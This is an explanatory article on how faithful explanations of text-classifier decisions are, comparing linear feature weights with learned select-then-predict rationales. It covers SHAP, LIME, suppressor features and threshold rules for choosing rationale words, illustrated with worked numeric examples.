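# Faithfulness of explanations in text classifiers: linear feature weights and learned rationale selection

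## Two ways to explain a text classifier's decision

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one or more categories from a fixed list. For example, it might filter spam, sort legal documents by subject, or decide whether a review is favourable. An explanation of one of its decisions often consists of a few words or sentences from the text. Researchers have two long-standing ways of finding them. They can use a classifier simple enough for a person to read its learned weights, and identify the words that counted most towards the decision. Or they can split the classifier into two parts, one that selects some of the text and another that decides from that selection alone.

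### One review, two kinds of model

A text classifier might have to label this one-sentence film review as positive or negative: "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me." Software first splits the sentence into tokens, the units the model processes. A token is a word or punctuation mark in older systems, and can be part of a word in many newer ones.

The simplest way to turn tokens into numbers is a bag of words, which records the words that occur in a text, sometimes with their frequency, and discards their order. Swapping "plot" and "acting" in the review changes its opinion but not its bag of words. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko applied this representation to 2,000 film reviews in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007). They turned each review into a list of 17,744 entries, one for every word or punctuation mark that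 occurred at least four times in the collection. An entry was 1 if the review contained that item and 0 otherwise. They then scaled each list to a standard vector length.

A linear classifier learns a number, called a feature weight, for each word in its vocabulary. To score a text, it multiplies each weight by the word's value in that text, such as its count, then adds up the results and a constant. The label depends on whether the total is above or below zero. In a classifier for film reviews, "superb" would probably have a large positive weight, "drags" a negative one and "the" a weight near zero. The weights are the same for every text. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) are the usual examples. Both compute the score this way but learn the weights differently.

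A rationale is the part of the text presented as the reason for a prediction. For the review above, it might be "superb" and "moved me". A linear classifier computes the score first, and a separate step then picks out the words that contributed most to it.

A select-then-predict model works in the opposite order. Its selector takes in the whole sentence and marks each token to keep or drop. Its predictor then assigns the label from only the kept tokens, say "acting is superb" and "moved me", without receiving the complaint about the plot. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) required the selection to be short and coherent, and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. The selector and predictor learned together from the target ratings alone, with no labels for which words to select.

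Other researchers train the two modules one after the other, which Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) call pipelined training in *From outputs to insights*. The term "encoder" can be confusing because it refers to different modules in different papers. Lei and colleagues call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder, whereas Mendez Guzman and colleagues call the selector an encoder and the predictor a decoder.

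### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a popular collection of news articles pairs 21,417 genuine articles, all from one news agency, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name, Reuters, in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that looked only for that word would sort more than 99% of the collection correctly, even though the word has no bearing on whether an article is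 true. Suppose that a linear classifier has learned a heavy weight for "Reuters", and that someone explains one of its "genuine" verdicts by highlighting "parliament", "spokesman" and "budget". Many readers would find this explanation plausible because those words suggest sober reporting, but it would be unfaithful because it leaves out the heavily weighted word. Highlighting "Reuters" would be faithful, and it would look odd enough for readers to notice that something is wrong with the classifier.

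In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a real example of this kind. They trained a non-linear SVM to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on held-out posts gave no sign of a problem, but their explanation method showed that for one post it had relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

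In Verma's audit, removing the agency's name, the subject labels and the duplicate articles lowered the classifier's F1 score (a measure of correct detection that is 1 at best) only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The score was still 0.926 after he deleted the 1,000 words with the highest weights. Without the obvious giveaway, the classifier relied on many small habits of style. A list of five words cannot fully explain such a decision, even if every word on it had real influence. This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg urge. They expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information.

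Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood how the model decides would not need the explanation. Testing whether people work better with explanations than without them does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens played no part in the predictions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly lists utility, meaning help towards a user's goal, separately from plausibility and faithfulness.

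How much harm a false explanation does depends on what the classifier is used for. A judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of its reasons, may be worse off than one who sees no reasons. This is still a concern in legal applications, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) treats the gap between convincing and accurate explanations as a central problem.

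### Two senses of "post-hoc"

Writers disagree about whether a linear classifier's explanations are post-hoc (made after the fact), largely because they use the word differently. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, call the weights of a linear model "built-in" and keep "post-hoc" for methods that estimate a model's behaviour from outside. One such method is Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME, which removes words from a text at random and fits a small linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Others contrast post-hoc with "intrinsic" explanation. In the intrinsic view, as *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) summarises it, only models designed to be explained can be explained. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists linear regression among the historical examples of models that are transparent by construction.

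In this sense the weights are not post-hoc, because they are the numbers that the classifier multiplies and adds. Lai and colleagues compared them with LIME, which estimates word importance from outside the model, by listing the ten most important words in a restaurant review under each method for the same linear SVM. The two lists shared five words: "quick", "even", "always", "fresh" and "favorite". The list from the SVM's weights also included "sauce" and "seating", while LIME's included "the", "be" and "you". Some of the difference may come from how the words were ranked, because Lai and colleagues ordered the SVM's words by the size of the weight alone, while LIME's scores depend on the effect of removing a word from this particular text.

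But nobody shows a reader all the weights, because there are too many to follow. Verma's classifiers had up to 50,000 features, and his articles averaged about 400 words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) describes a typical way to shorten the list. For each text, the procedure computes how much each word present raised or lowered the score of the predicted class, then keeps the few words that raised it most and the few that lowered it most. The classifier has already made its prediction by then, so the number of words kept doesn't affect it.

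This is the other sense of "post-hoc", in which a step that had no part in the prediction produces the explanation afterwards. Both descriptions of a linear classifier are therefore correct, because its weights are built in and the rationale selected from them is post-hoc. The word scores are exact, so any unfaithfulness must come from the choice of which words to show.

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor sees only the words the selector has chosen, so if the selector drops "superb", the predictor cannot use it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing rationales, therefore call such models faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg would want this claim tested. They recall that researchers considered attention, the weights a neural network uses to mix information from different tokens, interpretable in itself until a series of experiments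 cast doubt on this. The selector is an obvious place to check for problems because it reads the whole text before passing on part of it.

### Rationales marked by people

Experiments usually measure plausibility by how much a model's rationale overlaps with the passages people marked as relevant in advance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) defines plausibility this way for hate-speech detection. Overlap is easier to compute than persuasion but not quite the same, and experiments seldom ask readers whether an explanation convinces them.

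The practice goes back to Zaidan and colleagues, who used it to improve classifiers rather than to explain them. One of them highlighted the phrases in 1,800 film reviews that would tell someone to see the film or avoid it, averaging between eight and nine per review. Training a linear SVM with these highlights raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Annotators were instructed to mark enough phrases to make a convincing case, but not to go out of their way to mark everything.

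That instruction matters for anyone who later treats such marks as the correct answers when scoring a model. In a trial with four annotators, pairs of them agreed on whether a review was positive or negative in 92% to 97% of cases, but they agreed much less on the reasons. The number of phrases marked per review ranged from about five for one annotator to about eleven for another, and the share of one annotator's phrases that overlapped at least partly with another's ranged from 40% to 80%. In four cases, a phrase that one annotator marked as support for a positive verdict overlapped with a phrase that another marked as support for a negative one. A model can therefore lose points for selecting good evidence because the annotator stopped before marking it.

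DeYoung and colleagues tried to fix this by collecting exhaustive marks for some of their test texts. They report annotator agreement on six of their seven datasets, with average Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### The beer reviews

Several of the best-known experiments on learned selection use beer reviews. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered almost 1.6 million of them from the website BeerAdvocate. Each review has free text and five ratings, for look, smell, taste, feel and the beer overall. Later papers often call look "appearance", smell "aroma" and feel "palate".

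McAuley and colleagues needed a labelled sample to find out which sentences discuss which aspect. They first had anonymous crowd workers label 1,000 reviews, but the workers' labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases, a kappa of 0.11. The researchers then hired two people who had shown that they knew about beer. Each spent roughly 40 hours labelling the same 1,000 reviews, and their kappa was 0.93.

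Lei and colleagues turned this sample into a test for rationales, using 994 labelled reviews. Their model predicts a rating, rescaled from 0–5 stars to a number between 0 and 1, so the original task is strictly regression, not classification. When the model predicts the rating for look, its rationale should lie within the sentences about look. In their opening example, a reviewer gives five stars for look, and the fitting rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

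The labellers marked what each sentence is about, but were not asked why the reviewer gave the rating. In a ten-word sentence about colour, only one word may express the judgement. Ratings for different aspects are also correlated (0.64 on average), because people who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell. A model could therefore predict the smell rating quite well from a sentence about taste. That sentence would be a faithful rationale for the prediction, but the test would count it as an error.

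Any rationale, whether it comes from linear weights or from a selector, therefore raises three separate questions: whether it is faithful to what the model used, whether it matches the passages that people mark, and how much accuracy is lost by using a model that can be explained in this way. A linear classifier loses accuracy because it is simple. In the 2019 comparison by Lai and colleagues, a linear SVM labelled 80.8% of single sentences from film reviews correctly, against 92.2% for BERT, a neural language model of the time. A select-then-predict model can have a network like BERT as its predictor, but the predictor can't use any evidence the selector leaves out.

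## From linear feature weights to word contributions

As a formula, a linear classifier's score for a text is

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j in the text, wⱼ is its weight and b is the constant. The product wⱼxⱼ is the feature's contribution, the amount it adds to this text's score.

Logistic regression converts the score f into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give higher probabilities. A linear SVM doesn't produce a probability by itself.

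### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression codes each word as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is −0.3. In the review "great acting slow plot moving", the contributions are +1.2 for "great", +0.4 for "acting", −0.8 for "slow", −0.1 for "plot" and +0.9 for "moving". Each contribution equals the word's weight because every value is 1. Adding the contributions to b gives a score of 1.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.786 that the review is positive.

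Anyone who has these six numbers can reproduce the prediction exactly and work out what the classifier would do if some of the words were missing. Without "moving", for example, the score would be 0.4 and the probability 0.599. A shortened list is generally not enough to do this, as the following table shows for a few selections.

| Words listed | Score from these words and b | Probability of "positive" |
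|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.3 | 0.786 |
| great, moving | 1.8 | 0.858 |
| great, moving, acting | 2.2 | 0.900 |
| great, moving, slow | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| great, acting | 1.3 | 0.786 |

The last row gives the right score only because the contributions of the three missing words happen to add up to zero. It leaves out "moving", the second most influential word in the review, and "slow", the main evidence for the opposite class. So a short list can reproduce the score and still be a poor account of how the classifier reached it.

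Contributions add up in the score, not in the probability. In this review, "moving" raises the probability from 0.599 to 0.786. In a review that scored 3 without the word, the same +0.9 would raise the probability only from 0.953 to 0.980.

### Complications with real features

Many text classifiers use TF-IDF values in place of the 0s and 1s. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the rest of the collection. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe a common version in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. This version multiplies the word's count in the text by log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of texts in the collection and Nⱼ is the number that contain the word. It then divides the values for each text by the square root of the sum of their squares, so every text's vector has length 1.

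The contributions still add up to the score, but a word's contribution no longer equals the effect of deleting it. Suppose the five words in the example have the same contributions as before and equal TF-IDF values, each 1/√5, or about 0.447. Deleting "slow" leaves four words with values of 0.5, so their contributions grow by 12%. The score rises to 2.38, whereas removing only the −0.8 that "slow" contributed would give 2.1. The same happens in any classifier that scales its text vectors to a standard length, including the one Zaidan and colleagues trained on film reviews.

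Classifiers often also have features for pairs of adjacent words, because "not good" means something different from "good". These pairs overlap with one another and with the single words, so scoring each word requires a rule for dividing up the pairs. If the example classifier had a feature for "slow plot" with a contribution of −0.6, giving half to each word would bring "slow" to −1.1 and "plot" to −0.4. Giving the full −0.6 to both words would count it twice, so the word scores would no longer add up to the total. The equal split is a convention, because the classifier's single number for the pair doesn't show which word matters more. Deleting a word can also create a new pair. Without "slow", "acting" would stand next to "plot", and the classifier may have a weight for "acting plot".

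Models that split words into smaller tokens have the opposite problem, which is easier to solve. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), a test of explanation methods on text, adds the scores of "bench" and "mark" to get a score for "benchmark".

With more than two classes, a linear classifier typically has separate weights for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. A word can then add a lot to the winning class's score without doing much to make that class win. If "season" adds 2.0 to the score for "hockey" and 1.9 to the score for "baseball", it may top the list for "hockey", but it favours hockey over baseball by only 0.1. This difference is also better defined than either contribution, because in multinomial logistic regression, adding the same number to a word's weight for every class changes its contributions but not the differences between them or the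 predicted probabilities.

Words can be ranked by signed contribution or by absolute size. In the example, the three words that most support the positive label by signed contribution are "great", "moving" and "acting", while the top three by absolute size are "great", "moving" and "slow". The absolute ranking better shows which words affected the score, but a reader who sees the highlighted words without their signs might take "slow" for praise.

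Absent words have a value of 0 and therefore contribute nothing, although their absence can be informative. A review that never uses the word "boring" is probably a little more likely to be favourable. To show this, one can rewrite the same classifier so that it measures each feature from its average:

f(x) = (b + Σ wⱼmⱼ) + Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the average value of feature j across the collection. The predictions stay the same, but the contributions change. If "great" occurs in 20% of reviews, its contribution in the example falls from 1.2 to 1.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.96. If "boring" has a weight of −1.5 and occurs in 10% of reviews, its absence contributes −1.5 × (0 − 0.1) = +0.15. Both sets of contributions are exact, but the original ones compare the review with an empty text, while the new ones compare it with an average review.

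### Shapley values and SHAP

If the features are independent of one another, the contributions measured from the average are also the classifier's Shapley values. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to share a team's winnings fairly among its members. Applied to a classifier, the method reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. Because the order can matter, a feature's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

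Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, give an example in which the order of adding words does matter. A simple program gives a text a score of 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. For a text with both words, "nice" adds 0.7 if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added after "good", so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.4. The Shapley value of "good" is 0.3, even though the program never reaches the rule about "good" when "nice" is present. Camburu and colleagues point out that this average over possible texts is a different kind of explanation from a list of the words that determined this one score, which would contain only "nice".

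In a linear classifier with independent features, revealing feature j changes the expected score by the same amount whichever other features are already known, so no averaging is needed. Before the method reveals the feature, its expected value is the mean mⱼ, so it adds wⱼmⱼ to the expected score. Afterwards it adds wⱼxⱼ. The change is wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ).

But words are not independent. In film reviews, for example, "special" is often followed by "effects". *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the Shapley values of a linear classifier with two correlated features. If the expected score takes the correlation into account, each feature's Shapley value depends partly on the value of the other feature. The popular SHAP method (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) avoids this by treating the features as independent, mainly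 to save computation. For a linear classifier, it therefore gives wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ) again.

### LIME and the recovery test

By default, LIME makes 5,000 shortened copies of a text by deleting words at random. It then fits a small linear model to these copies, counting those closest to the original most, and uses the model's weights as the word scores. Because LIME only deletes words, it can't score a word that isn't in the text.

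Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for a linear model with TF-IDF values, LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the word's contribution. The factor is above 1 because deleting words increases the TF-IDF values of the rest. It is the same for every word, so the ranking is right. Their proof assumes that all the shortened copies count equally and that no single word dominates the text, but the result also matched their experiments with LIME's default settings. They know of no principled way to choose the setting that controls how much the closest copies count, and in one experiment the score of the word "came" changed from negative to positive when they varied it.

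Several years earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues had tested LIME on models whose features they already knew. They trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, with 1,600 training reviews for each product. Each model could use at most ten features for any one review, and LIME could name ten words per review. On the 400 test reviews for each product, LIME found on average more than 90% of the features the model used, for both types of model. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, did poorly on the decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect on the prediction.

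The result is encouraging, but the test measures only recall. Each explanation has ten places and there are at most ten correct features, so a method can include some wrong words without losing points. The score also doesn't depend on whether the signs or sizes are right. Camburu and colleagues accept that such a test accurately measures faithfulness to the simple models, but warn that these models may not represent large neural networks. This matters less to users of linear classifiers, who can read the contributions directly and don't need LIME.

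### Words that share a weight

Exact contributions show how the classifier reached its score, but they can mislead readers about the texts it learned from. One reason is that correlated words can share their weight in many ways. Suppose "special" and "effects" always occur together in the training reviews, and each is coded as present or absent. Only the sum of their weights then affects the scores for these reviews, so weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 would all produce the same scores.

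Which of these the classifier learns depends largely on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that helps it work on new texts. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it favours an equal split (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, compared with 1² + 0² = 1). An L1 penalty adds up their absolute sizes, which rules out 3 and −2 but gives the other two options the same penalty. When two words overlap almost perfectly, L1 tends to keep one and set the weight of the other to zero.

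The choice of penalty can therefore change the explanation without changing the predictions much. With an equal split, "special" and "effects" each contribute 0.5 and rank below a word like "slow", which contributes −0.8. If "effects" gets the whole weight, it ranks above "slow", and "special" disappears from the list. A word with zero weight may still be related to the label, because another word may have received the weight for both.

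### Suppressor features

A large weight doesn't show that a word is related to the label either. A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the label but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In the simplest case, the label is a signal s, the first feature is the signal plus noise, and the second feature is the noise alone:

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, so x₁ − x₂ = s

A linear classifier with weights of 1 and −1 recovers the label perfectly. If signal and noise are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases.

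| Signal (label) | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Score x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

By itself, x₂ is useless for predicting the label, because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. But it has as large a weight as x₁, and in the two middle rows, where x₁ is 0, the whole score comes from x₂.

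Something similar could happen with words. Suppose many reviewers on a film website end with "have a great day", whether or not they liked the film. The count of "great" in a review is then the number of times the word expresses praise plus the number of sign-offs, and the count of "day" is the number of sign-offs. A classifier could learn a positive weight for "great" and a negative weight of the same size for "day", even though "day" is just as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones.

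Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used the two-feature case to warn brain researchers against reading classifier weights as a map of brain activity. They also constructed an example in which the uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative feature had a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other feature only 0.04, but their best linear combination reached 0.92.

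They then simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors each, trained logistic regression on them, and compared the learned weights with the true pattern of the signal across the sensors. The correlation was 0.44 without regularisation, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Regularisation did not remove the large weights on sensors unrelated to the signal. They propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output. In the two-feature case, this gives x₂ a value of exactly zero. In the simulation, the resulting patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

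Wilming and colleagues (2023) give a more general formula. When the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, the best weight for the suppressor is −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative feature, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. Weak correlation therefore means a small weight, unless the informative feature is much noisier than the suppressor. Most pairs of words in a big vocabulary seldom occur together, so strong suppressors are probably less common in text than among neighbouring brain sensors, though stock phrases are an exception.

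The same analysis shows that LIME and SHAP also assign importance to the suppressor, as do tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy. In the two-feature case, removing x₂ leaves the noise in x₁ uncancelled, so predictions get worse and x₂ looks important. Researchers still use this case to study newer methods, for example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

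Evidence from text is more limited. GECOBench uses 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of classic books, each written in a male, a female and a non-binary version. Only the gendered words differ between versions, so only they can indicate the label. The researchers trained versions of BERT and a small attention model to classify the sentences, and measured how much of each explanation's total importance fell on the gendered words. When only the words for a sentence's subject changed, the share was below 25% for most methods, although the trained versions of BERT classified at least 90% of the sentences correctly. No method did better than scoring each word by the covariance between its TF-IDF value and the label, which doesn't use the model.

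The explanations may still have been faithful. BERT had already learned from other texts and, as Wilming and colleagues recognise, may have used some of the irrelevant words. The covariance method also had an advantage, because the relation between words and labels in these sentences is mostly linear. In the small attention model, which had learned from these sentences alone, multiplying each input by the model's sensitivity to it came very close to the covariance method. In a linear classifier, this product is the input's contribution.

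In a newer experiment, reported in *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs. In one version of the training images, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In another it was equally common on both, and in a third no image had one. Five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in test images regardless of which version the network had learned from. The watermark's presence explained over 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while its link to the label in training explained at most 3%. A linear text classifier doesn't have this problem, because a word with zero weight contributes zero however conspicuous it is. Neither experiment planted a suppressor word in texts for a linear classifier, so neither shows how often real vocabularies contain strong suppressors.

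### Faithful to the model or true of the data

The weight of a suppressor describes the model faithfully, although *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that suppressors refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. The classifier in the sign-off example subtracts from the score for every "day", so deleting only that word would raise the score. The weight misleads only readers who take it to mean that unhappy reviewers write "day" more often. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, draw this distinction between explaining how the world works and explaining how the model works.

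The covariance remedy has the opposite weakness. As *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out, its results depend on the weights only through the predictions. Two classifiers that make the same predictions get the same pattern, even if one ignores features the other relies on. The pattern may describe the data well, but it can't show which words a particular classifier used.

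Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether "used" has a clear meaning here. In the two-feature case, the score is statistically independent of x₂, because the classifier subtracts exactly the noise that x₁ contains. In the sign-off example, deleting "day" alone changes the score, but deleting the whole phrase "have a great day" does not. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute to predict job performance or removing its influence from some other feature. These two cases call for very different responses, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

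If faithfulness means reflecting what the model computed, the word contributions of a linear classifier are faithful, including those of suppressors. Finding out whether a surprising word is a real clue to the label requires looking at the texts. Martens and Provost found "welcome" among the words that led a classifier to label a web page as adult content. This seemed odd until they realised that the front pages of such sites often welcome visitors and ask them to confirm their age. A suppressor would have looked just as odd, so the list of words alone could not have settled whether "welcome" was a real clue.

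## Thresholds that turn word scores into a rationale

A threshold rule uses the score of every token to select the few that a reader sees. The scores can be exact contributions or estimates from a method such as LIME.

Different rules can give quite different rationales for the same scores. The table below applies several rules to the earlier example, "great acting slow plot moving", whose words contribute +1.2, +0.4, −0.8, −0.1 and +0.9.

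| Rule | Setting | Selected words |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, by signed score | k = 2 | great, moving |
| Top-k, by signed score | k = 3 | great, moving, acting |
| Top-k, by absolute size | k = 3 | great, moving, slow |
| Fixed share of the text | 20% | great |
| Best contiguous span | k = 2 | great acting |
| Absolute cutoff | above 0.1 | great, acting, moving |
| Share of supporting contribution | 80% | great, moving |

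### How the rules work

The top-k rule sorts the tokens by score and keeps the first k, wherever they appear in the text. It returns k tokens even if more or fewer matter. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) point out in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that the rule can leave out a token that scores almost as high as the last one kept, or include low-scoring tokens even when a large gap separates them from those ranked above. In the example, a signed top-4 would have to include "plot", which counts slightly against the positive label.

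With a fixed share, k is a percentage of each text's length, on the assumption that longer texts contain a larger number of important words. The rule fails when a short text needs most of its words or a long one needs only a few. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) gives the example of the review "It's just incredibly dull". With a limit of 20%, the rationale was "incredibly", which leaves out "dull", the word that expresses the judgement. In a 700-word review, the same limit would allow 140 words.

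The contiguous rule adds up the scores in every run of k neighbouring tokens and keeps the run with the highest total. In the example, the four runs of two words have totals of 1.6, −0.4, −0.9 and 0.8, so the rule keeps "great acting". Its total is lower than the 2.1 for "great" and "moving", because the rule can't combine words from opposite ends of the text. Longer runs may also have to include words that oppose the label. The best run of three is "great acting slow", which totals 0.8. However, participants in a study reported in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) found contiguous excerpts easier to read than scattered words.

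An absolute cutoff keeps every token whose score exceeds a set value, so the number of tokens kept can vary. Camburu and colleagues, for example, counted tokens with a score above 0.1 as important. According to Kamp and colleagues, scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences, which makes an absolute cutoff difficult to use. Scores also shrink with text length in a linear classifier that scales its text vectors to length 1. If all the words in a text have equal TF-IDF values, a word with a weight of 1 contributes 0.447 in a five-word text and 0.1 in a hundred-word text. A cutoff of 0.2 would keep the word in the first text and drop it in the second. Without this scaling, a word coded as present or absent contributes the same amount in both texts.

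Another rule adds words, largest contribution first, until they make up a given share of the total supporting contribution. In the example, the supporting contributions add up to 2.5. "Great" accounts for 48% of this, and "great" and "moving" together for 84%, so a target of 80% selects both. The total has to exclude the opposing words. Otherwise it would be 1.6, and "great" and "moving" would account for 131% of it. The rule produces short rationales when a few words dominate, but long ones when the evidence is spread out. If 100 words contribute equally, a target of 80% selects 80 of them.

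### One budget for each text or for the whole dataset

All these rules treat each text separately. Jain and colleagues also tried sharing one budget across a dataset, so that texts with higher scores got longer rationales. Suppose the dataset includes a second review, "fine film", with contributions of +0.3 and +0.1. A shared budget of three words would go to "great", "moving" and "acting", and leave the second review without a rationale. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues first gave every text a minimum number of words. For contiguous rationales, they started with the shortest allowed span in each text, then repeatedly lengthened whichever span would gain the most from one more token.

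They trained a separate predictor on the selected words and compared its F1 score under the two kinds of budget. They concluded that the two performed about the same. That holds for top-k selection, but less clearly for contiguous spans. In five of the ten comparisons with contiguous spans, the shared budget had a lower F1 score by a statistically significant margin of up to 0.043. It did not do significantly better in any comparison.

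### How researchers choose k

A common choice for k, used by DeYoung and colleagues, is the average length of the human rationales in the same dataset. Jain and colleagues round this average to the nearest 10% of the text, and use 20% for datasets without human rationales. Others simply pick a number, and the examples Kamp and colleagues list include 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 and 11.

The human average depends heavily on the instructions to the annotators. In the film reviews, the marked passages cover on average 9% of a training review but 31% of a test review, because DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for the test reviews. Jain and colleagues therefore set k at 30%. The training reviews would have given 10%, and neither figure measures how many words a classifier relied on.

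A fixed k can also favour some scoring methods over others. Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored the words with six methods and compared each method's top k with the words people had marked. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both work by changing the input, matched the human marks better at small k. Gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, needed a larger k to match them equally well. LIME would therefore compare more favourably at k = 2 than at k = 8. Overlap also tends to rise as k approaches the length of the text, because all methods eventually select every word.

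Kamp and colleagues propose using the scores to set k, the number of tokens selected, by choosing each token whose score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and the average for the text. This rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens with a version of SHAP and 7.3 with Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, while people had marked about 4, with a standard deviation of 3. For another gradient method, the rule raised agreement with the other methods by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of 1, by only 0.02 compared with a k of 4, and not at all compared with any k above 5. The rule is therefore mainly useful when no human rationales are available to suggest a reasonable k.

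In the example, the average contribution is 0.32, and the rule selects "great" and "moving" if a word at the edge of the text only needs a higher contribution than its one neighbour. The rule drops "acting", although its contribution of 0.4 is above average, because "great" is next to it and has a higher contribution. Dropping such words makes sense for a neural network whose scores spread over a whole phrase. In a bag-of-words classifier, a word's contribution doesn't depend on its neighbours, so there is no reason to drop "acting".

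In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) add that earlier rules of this kind did not explicitly account for negative scores. One word with a strongly negative score lowers the average, so words with weak scores can pass the threshold.

### The smallest set of words that changes the class

Instead of choosing k, Martens and Provost ask which words would have to be absent for the classifier to choose a different class. They define an explanation as a set of words in the text such that removing every occurrence of these words changes the class, but removing only some of the words in the set does not.

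In the example, removing any single word leaves the label positive. The score falls from 1.3 to 0.1 without "great", to 0.4 without "moving" and to 0.9 without "acting". Removing both "great" and "moving" lowers it to −0.8 and changes the label. Removing "great" and "acting" also changes the label, with a score of −0.3, so the review has two explanations of the smallest possible size. Removing "acting" and "moving" leaves the score at exactly 0, on the boundary between the classes.

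For a linear classifier with two classes and 0/1 features, one can find a smallest set of words whose removal changes the class by removing the supporting words one at a time, largest contribution first, until the class changes. Removing a word lowers the score by exactly its contribution and leaves the other contributions unchanged, so removing the m words with the largest contributions lowers the score the most of any m words. If that doesn't change the class, removing any other m words won't either. Martens and Provost extend the proof to word counts and TF-IDF values, provided that removing a word sets its own value to zero and does not affect the others.

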